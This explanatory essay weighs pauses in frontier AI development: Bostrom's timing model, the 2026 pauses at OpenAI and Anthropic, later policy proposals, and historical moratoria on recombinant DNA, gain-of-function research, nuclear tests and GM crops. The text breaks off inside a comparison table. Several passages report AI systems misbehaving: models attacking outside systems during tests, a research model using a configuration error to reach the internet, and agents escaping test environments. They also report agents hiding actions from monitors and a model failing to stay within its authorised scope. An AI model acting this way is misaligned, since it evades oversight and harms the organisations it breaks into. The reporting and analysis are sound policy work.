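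In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to weigh such losses against the risk. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by ending ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

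Bostrom's results on waiting are less extreme. When the initial risk is low, his model usually favours launching at once. Otherwise the best delay is typically a few years, and is shorter if safety research is either very fast or very slow. He would generally move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and pause briefly before fully deploying it. This is an argument against pausing in 2023 and for pausing later.

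His figures also allow a rough estimate of how many lives a six-month delay could lose. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in half a year, which is nearly 0.4% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths and that a pause delays it by the full six months. The pause then saves more people alive today than the delay loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.5%. If developers later recover half the lost time, the required reduction falls to about 0.2 points.

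This calculation leaves out people who have not been born yet. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the usual reply to arguments for speed, which is that a delay postpones the benefits of AI while extinction ends them permanently. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if future generations count. He left those generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he warns in a note on the paper that an overall judgement would need factors it does not cover. Haggstrom, who signed the 2023 letter, still calls the paper a case for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead* and finds that position "abhorrent".

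Economists have reached similarly divided results. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, growth is a poor reason to risk extinction. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept much more risk.

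The initial risk of extinction matters most for anyone who counts only people alive today. Such a person would not find the pause worthwhile if they put that risk below 0.2%, even if the pause removed it entirely and developers recovered half the lost time. At 10%, a small improvement in safety would be enough, but it would have to come from lessons or institutions that still mattered when dangerous systems arrived. A jump in progress or a less careful rival could also cancel out the improvement. Researchers could learn only a limited amount from GPT-4, so the letter's best chance of reducing risk probably lay in the rules and agreements that a pause might have started.

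## Has any government or AI company halted frontier development since the letter?

By December 2026, no government had imposed a general halt on training AI models, whether at GPT-4's level or that of any later model. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work that year, for periods from eleven days to at least six weeks, but kept selling their existing products.

### What governments did instead

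In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message, but they asked for a world summit on powerful AI instead of a halt. The British government held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration. They agreed to cooperate on identifying the risks of frontier AI, but none of them promised to halt development.

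In the United States, President Biden obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies to test their systems before release. In October 2023 he ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for GPT-4, the level at which the signatories had wanted training to stop. The order did not require developers to get permission for training, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

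Governments came closer to the idea of a halt in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves. The promise had no legal force.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither government announced any limit on training.

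The U.S. government came closest to stopping a frontier developer in June 2026, when an export-control directive took two Anthropic models offline but left the company free to train others.

Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further. Companies that broke its pause could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Los Angeles Times reported in September that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up other AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders,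 Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Democrats then won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. This has made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, though most of the proposals under discussion would regulate AI development without halting it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's first pause came after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each job before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers use feedback on the results to adjust it.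 Models gain much of their ability to act on their own at this stage.

A second cause arose on August 7, when OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI kept much of its work on Astra on hold until it could move that work to more secure computers. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

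OpenAI used the time to isolate its research environments from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. If the new system raises a top-priority alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Much of the company's work continued, including smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Astra began to reach customers on September 3, less than a month after OpenAI slowed its development.

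The September pause was shorter but covered more. On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their closed test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and found no easy way that agents could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them.

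Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

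OpenAI had also planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the first Astra as its most aligned model. In tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and the first Astra never did. Those good results evidently did not carry over to the next model. OpenAI still has GPT-6.1 Astra, however, and can continue to study or train it.

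### Anthropic's pauses and its abandoned pledge

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. A month later it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks.

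Anthropic's larger step was to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Unlike OpenAI, it says no incident prompted the delay. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

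*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone will decide when the work is good enough. It also cites the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before its stock market listing, in which the company told investors it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date. It is harder to establish how much the delay slowed the company's progress. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, while pretraining of the next model was on hold.

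An earlier delay was longer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". However, the model was already finished during those months, and Anthropic was delaying its release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety rules, once committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version, it does not promise to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. The November delay does not restore the old pledge, because Anthropic can shorten or end it at will. Still, Anthropic chose to wait even though it had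 recently given itself more freedom to continue, which is some evidence that a developer can slow down without a binding promise.

### What rivals did, and why these are not sector moratoria

Google launched four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which means using AI systems to build more capable ones that then do the same. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, a month before Anthropic's delay was due to begin.

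A sector moratorium, such as California's on chatbot toys, binds everyone who does the same activity. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic each applied only to the company that made them. Even if all the leading companies had happened to stop in the same week, each could have resumed without permission. The pauses also weren't orders against a single company, since no regulator imposed them.

A company can make its own systems safer by pausing, as OpenAI did when it found and repaired weaknesses, but it cannot give society more time if its competitors keep going. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a rival that kept working could use the delay to close a large part of Anthropic's lead, or to extend its own.

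### Later calls to stop or slow down

People inside and outside the industry have made further appeals since 2023. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, signed by researchers and executives, said only that the danger of extinction from AI deserved attention. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 again called for a halt, this time to a kind of system that did not yet exist.

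Anthropic itself raised the possibility of a pause on June 4, 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who lead its internal research and its policy work, proposed a globally coordinated agreement to slow frontier development or stop it temporarily, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company loosely modeled the proposal on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reported that the company said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

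A month later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

In September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

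On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for an American law. Later that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested common limits for AI laboratories in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

None of these calls is binding. The last column of the table shows who each call would bind if others adopted it.

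| Date | Signatories or authors | Request | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | More than 350 researchers and executives at first, including Altman and Amodei | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody, as it names no measure |
| October 2025 | More than 800 researchers and public figures at first | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Anyone trying to build superintelligence |
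| June 2026 | Favaro and Clark, for Anthropic | A coordinated slowdown or temporary pause | Leading laboratories worldwide |
| July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Develop the tools to pace automated AI development | Nobody yet; it asks the US government for support |
| September 2026 | More than 60 civil society organisations and experts | A global moratorium on frontier AI | Frontier developers worldwide |
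| November 30, 2026 | Amodei | Five principles for legislation, including a waiting period | Frontier developers subject to US law |
| November 30, 2026 | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence, and safeguards at each threshold | Laboratories that accept the standards |

The companies' proposals became more specific over these months, but none includes the general halt that the 2023 signatories wanted. Altman and Amodei have each signed or written more than one of these proposals, so they come from fewer separate groups in the industry than their number suggests.

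### Amodei's waiting period

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step alone and began working with METR in October.

His November essay sets out the plan as five elements of a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of powerful models before training them or using them internally. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block their training or deployment. Companies would host embedded evaluators, observe a waiting period before using a new model to help build its successor, and meet stricter safety standards as their models became more capable. States could pass stronger laws,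 and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. During that time, a company could not use its new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares this to "a control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and exempts safety work from it.

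Such a wait can slow the development of the next model. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a company needs six months to build a successor with the help of its old model, but only three with the help of its new one. If it has to wait 90 days to use the new model, it does half the work with the old one in the first three months and the rest with the new one in six weeks. The successor arrives after four and a half months instead of three. With a 60-day wait it arrives after four months, and with Anthropic's 14-day wait after about 3.2.

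In this example, the wait reduces the acceleration but does not eliminate it. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The rule would restrain a faster system more. If the new model could do the whole job in two weeks, a 90-day wait would extend that to a little over three months. The wait is therefore a better guard against a sudden explosion in AI abilities than against the speed-up already happening.

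It also depends on distinguishing capability research from safety research, which can be hard. A model that finds errors in training code, for example, helps with both. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company decides which research is which, but a law would need someone else to decide.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

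The first reason is an argument against a pause by the United States alone or by one company. It is much weaker against a pause that China also observed, which is the kind Anthropic had raised in June. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If Amodei thinks it would not, his objection must rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that confidence without explaining it, and does not show how Anthropic would notice if it were misplaced.

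Amodei wants the government to be able to stop the development of a particular model that has become too powerful to contain easily. The government would issue orders against one company under published rules, and could stop training as well as use. He rejects a halt that applies before anyone has found a fault in a particular system.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Laboratories would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

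OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight each time has a perplexity of 8. This is a more direct measure than training compute because it would also reflect improvements from more efficient methods.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures, but calculates them on internal code that outsiders cannot examine. Two companies could therefore report the same perplexity for models with quite different abilities.

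The larger gap is in enforcement. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not. They give governments no specific role. They say they want common standards because OpenAI's September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and the company did not know whether others were taking comparable care. Amodei would address that problem with a law, since he thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

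### Self-interest, half measures and China

Some critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect their own position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that established labs with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it. The first objection applies mainly to firms trying to reach the frontier, because the law Amodei describes would not cover smaller developers. The second is harder to dismiss after the June directive, which officials imposed by private letter and never had to defend in court.

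Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October that did none of what Amodei now proposes. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

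Others think the proposals are far too weak. Sanders argues that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not merely slow down, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot safely approve models one at a time, because nobody knows how to predict reliably what a model might do. Companies could then continue dangerous development with official approval. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this, since his embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. A moratorium would face the same problem, because deciding when it was safe to lift would require the same reliable tests, which do not yet exist.

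The evaluators are also the companies' best answer to the question of how anyone can check a voluntary pause. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have fallen short here, because they have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

China has its own reason for distrust. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing, yet in the same essay he backs three bills that would tighten controls on technology exports. One would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI also supports all three. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the Americans want both countries to slow down while the United States keeps the better chips. Amodei answers that the American lead allows the United States to be cautious, and that other measures can restrain China in the meantime. That argument may persuade Congress,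 but it gives Beijing little reason to agree to a limit.

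## What do moratoria on other technologies show?

Distrust between rivals has not always prevented a halt. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that society had "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before, and the Future of Life Institute gave four examples in a note: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Its staff later added the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Only some of these were pauses, and none involved rival governments agreeing to stop. The institute left out two halts that involved several governments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from about 1998 to 2004.

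### Recombinant DNA: the call to stop

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg called off the experiment in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). A year later, researchers found a much easier way to join DNA. Scientists who heard about it at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

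In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories could not agree about a much larger class of work, putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and asked only for caution there.

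They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. An international meeting early the next year would review the question. A biologist could usually tell from the design of an experiment whether the request covered it, whereas an AI laboratory would find it harder to tell whether its next model would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

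The request was not binding, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". That is hard to prove, since nobody inspected laboratories. But researchers were under pressure to comply. One supplier shipped its DNA-cutting enzymes with a printed notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments.

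### What Asilomar decided

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Peterson counts 153 participants, including 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some scientists did not want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become permanent. Others thought that if they seemed careless, governments would ban the research. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested giving each type of experiment a risk level, with safety measures to match. The participants could then argue about each type of experiment without accepting or rejecting the whole field.

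They settled on four levels. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed airlocks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and a shower on the way out. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which would protect people even if a researcher made a mistake.

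The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the work could go ahead with these safeguards. The participants deferred only a few kinds of experiments, mainly those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The Asilomar conference, which the Future of Life Institute's FAQ cites as a precedent for a pause, mostly ended the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments. Its organisers also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the question of whether anyone should do such research at all, and critics complained about this at the time. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause to address much wider questions, including jobs and the control of civilisation. Asilomar is a precedent for agreeing on laboratory safety, but not for settling those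 wider questions.

### The 1976 guidelines and how they loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules. An early draft was so lenient that 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and Berg objected too. The NIH committee tightened the draft in December 1975.

The guidelines NIH issued on June 23, 1976, applied to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use weakened *E. coli* of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH also prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

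NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold that money. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", and some communities were threatening to ban the research themselves. A colleague warned him that researchers were close to mutiny. The original moratorium had lasted seven months when Asilomar ended most of it, though Peterson dates the return to experiments to the guidelines, which came almost two years after Berg's letter. By either date, scientists did not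 have to keep up a purely voluntary halt for long.

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. Public hearings, a legal review and disputes with environmental groups then delayed the revision until January 1979. One plaintiff sued to block an experiment designed to measure the risk, but the court refused.

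Once NIH had a procedure, it loosened the rules quickly. The 1979 version exempted many experiments that scientists now judged harmless. In January 1980 NIH lowered the safety requirements for some experiments with K-12, which researchers used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to simplify the guidelines but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

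In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Some would have stopped all of it until the risks had been assessed. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. That probably made it easier to loosen the rules later, because NIH could change its own guidelines without waiting for Congress.

Recombinant DNA is the best precedent on the institute's list. Scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, wrote rules, and relaxed them as evidence came in. But it was an easy test of restraint. The technique had no practical use yet, one agency paid for most of the work, and the first people at risk were the researchers themselves. The people who signed the 1974 letter were running the leading experiments, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2023 letter. Since the danger turned out to be small, the case cannot show how well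 a voluntary halt would hold if the danger were real and the rewards were large.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. The disputed experiments make viruses deadlier or easier to catch. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt in January 2012 that ended up lasting a year.

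The American pause came in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still study natural strains, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later allowed ten to continue.

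Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered, based on what each was likely to produce, though nobody could be certain of the result beforehand. In 2016 they let the US group EcoHealth Alliance continue supporting work on hybrid bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, provided the work stopped if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. "Pause" is an accurate name for those three years, but it applied only to one government's funding and did not restrict privately funded laboratories or other countries.

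In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and wherever he judged oversight inadequate. He also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order covers many more pathogens than the 2014 pause, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing the policy, so the halt, which was meant to be short, became open-ended.

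### Germline editing and cloning

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and any resulting child can pass the change on to their own children. Françoise Baylis and three colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used the annual budget since late 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications. Most of the other prohibitions have no end date, so they are bans rather than moratoria.

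In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. China's rules forbade such work but carried no specific criminal penalty, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

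Outsiders learned of the experiment only after the twins were born, when journalists found out about it and He Jiankui publicised it himself. Scientists around the world condemned him, and the prohibition still deterred nearly everyone else. But a pregnancy with an edited embryo looks like any other, so authorities could not reliably catch someone who kept quiet.

In March 2019 Baylis, the geneticist Eric Lander and 16 others, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on using germline editing to make children. Governments would promise to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each could set its own policy, following public notice and debate. No such agreement followed. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year Preventive, a US start-up, announced it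 had raised $30 million for research on editing embryos. Until then companies had little financial incentive to develop the technique, partly because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

Most restrictions on human cloning are also bans. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton withheld federal funding from human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Many countries then outlawed human cloning, although the United States never passed a federal ban. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, so a doctor trying to clone a person would have expected many failures and perhaps severely ill children. Few people wanted human clones enough to accept those risks, so cloning is weak evidence that governments can stop something profitable.

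Eugenics does not belong on the list of paused technologies. It was a movement to control who had children, and governments practised it by force. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. They abandoned those laws because people came to see them as unjust and scientifically unsound, and nobody proposed resuming the sterilisations once they could be done more safely.

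### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, but the United States and Britain did not immediately follow. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from October 31, when test-ban talks were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, but after two final Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Each government's restraint depended on the others', and all three faced pressure from a public frightened of radioactive fallout.

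Large explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect from a distance, but small underground ones could be mistaken for earthquakes. The rivals never agreed on how many inspections would be needed to tell the two apart. American scientists also carried out about 35 experiments at Los Alamos, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, because they did not consider these weapons tests.

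France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then Eisenhower had let his formal pledge lapse and promised only to give notice before resuming tests. The moratorium ended in August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It set off more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. Preparing such a series takes a long time, so Soviet scientists must have been working on it while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

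The nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, the year the moratorium began, and 178 in 1962, after it had ended. The 1962 total is still the highest for any year. The moratorium had stopped explosions but not weapons design, so scientists on both sides had a stock of designs to try. Opponents of an AI pause expect a similar jump in progress once it ends. However, the Berlin crisis and the arms race would have pushed the number of nuclear tests up anyway.

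In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. They had agreed to ban the kinds of test they could detect. The earlier halt probably helped by keeping the talks going, and it shows that rivals can stop a strategically important activity without a treaty. It also shows that a party can quickly leave such an arrangement if it has been free to prepare to resume.

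### The EU's halt on genetically modified crops

From October 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) products, although it had a working approval procedure. In June 1999 five member states, including France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Other governments were also reluctant. No law ordered a halt, but applications stalled across the whole bloc. Of all these cases, this de facto moratorium is the closest to a jurisdiction-wide halt on a commercial technology.

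Companies had a lot to lose, because American farmers were switching rapidly to GM soybeans and maize, and European approval would have opened one of the world's richest markets. Products the EU had already approved stayed legal. The halt ended in May 2004, after the new rules had taken effect, when the European Commission approved imports of a type of GM sweetcorn.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt on approving genetically modified products. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that the resulting "undue delay" in approvals broke the trade agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The panel also ruled against six member states' bans on products the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper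 risk assessments.

The panel's main objection was that officials had neither approved nor refused the applications. It did not decide whether GM food was safe, or say that the EU had to approve it. A government that halts a product by delaying its decision has no decision or evidence to defend when someone challenges the halt.

The ruling changed little in European fields. Since 2015, member states have been able to forbid farmers to grow GM crops even if the EU has approved them, and many have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain, but the EU imports large amounts of GM animal feed. The temporary halt thus led to a lasting restriction on cultivation, while imports continued. Some of the industry also left Europe. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, saying that too many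 Europeans rejected the technology.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out eugenics. The entries on commercial value and detection are judgements.

| Case | Number of actors | Commercial value at the time | Ease of detecting a breach | Who controlled the money | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small research field in several countries | None yet, but promising | Hard from outside, easier for colleagues | Mostly NIH | Safety rules graded by risk |
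| Gain-of-function research, US, 2014 | 21 federally funded projects | Low | Fairly easy through grant reports | The US government | A new review system in 2017; stricter limits came in 2025 |
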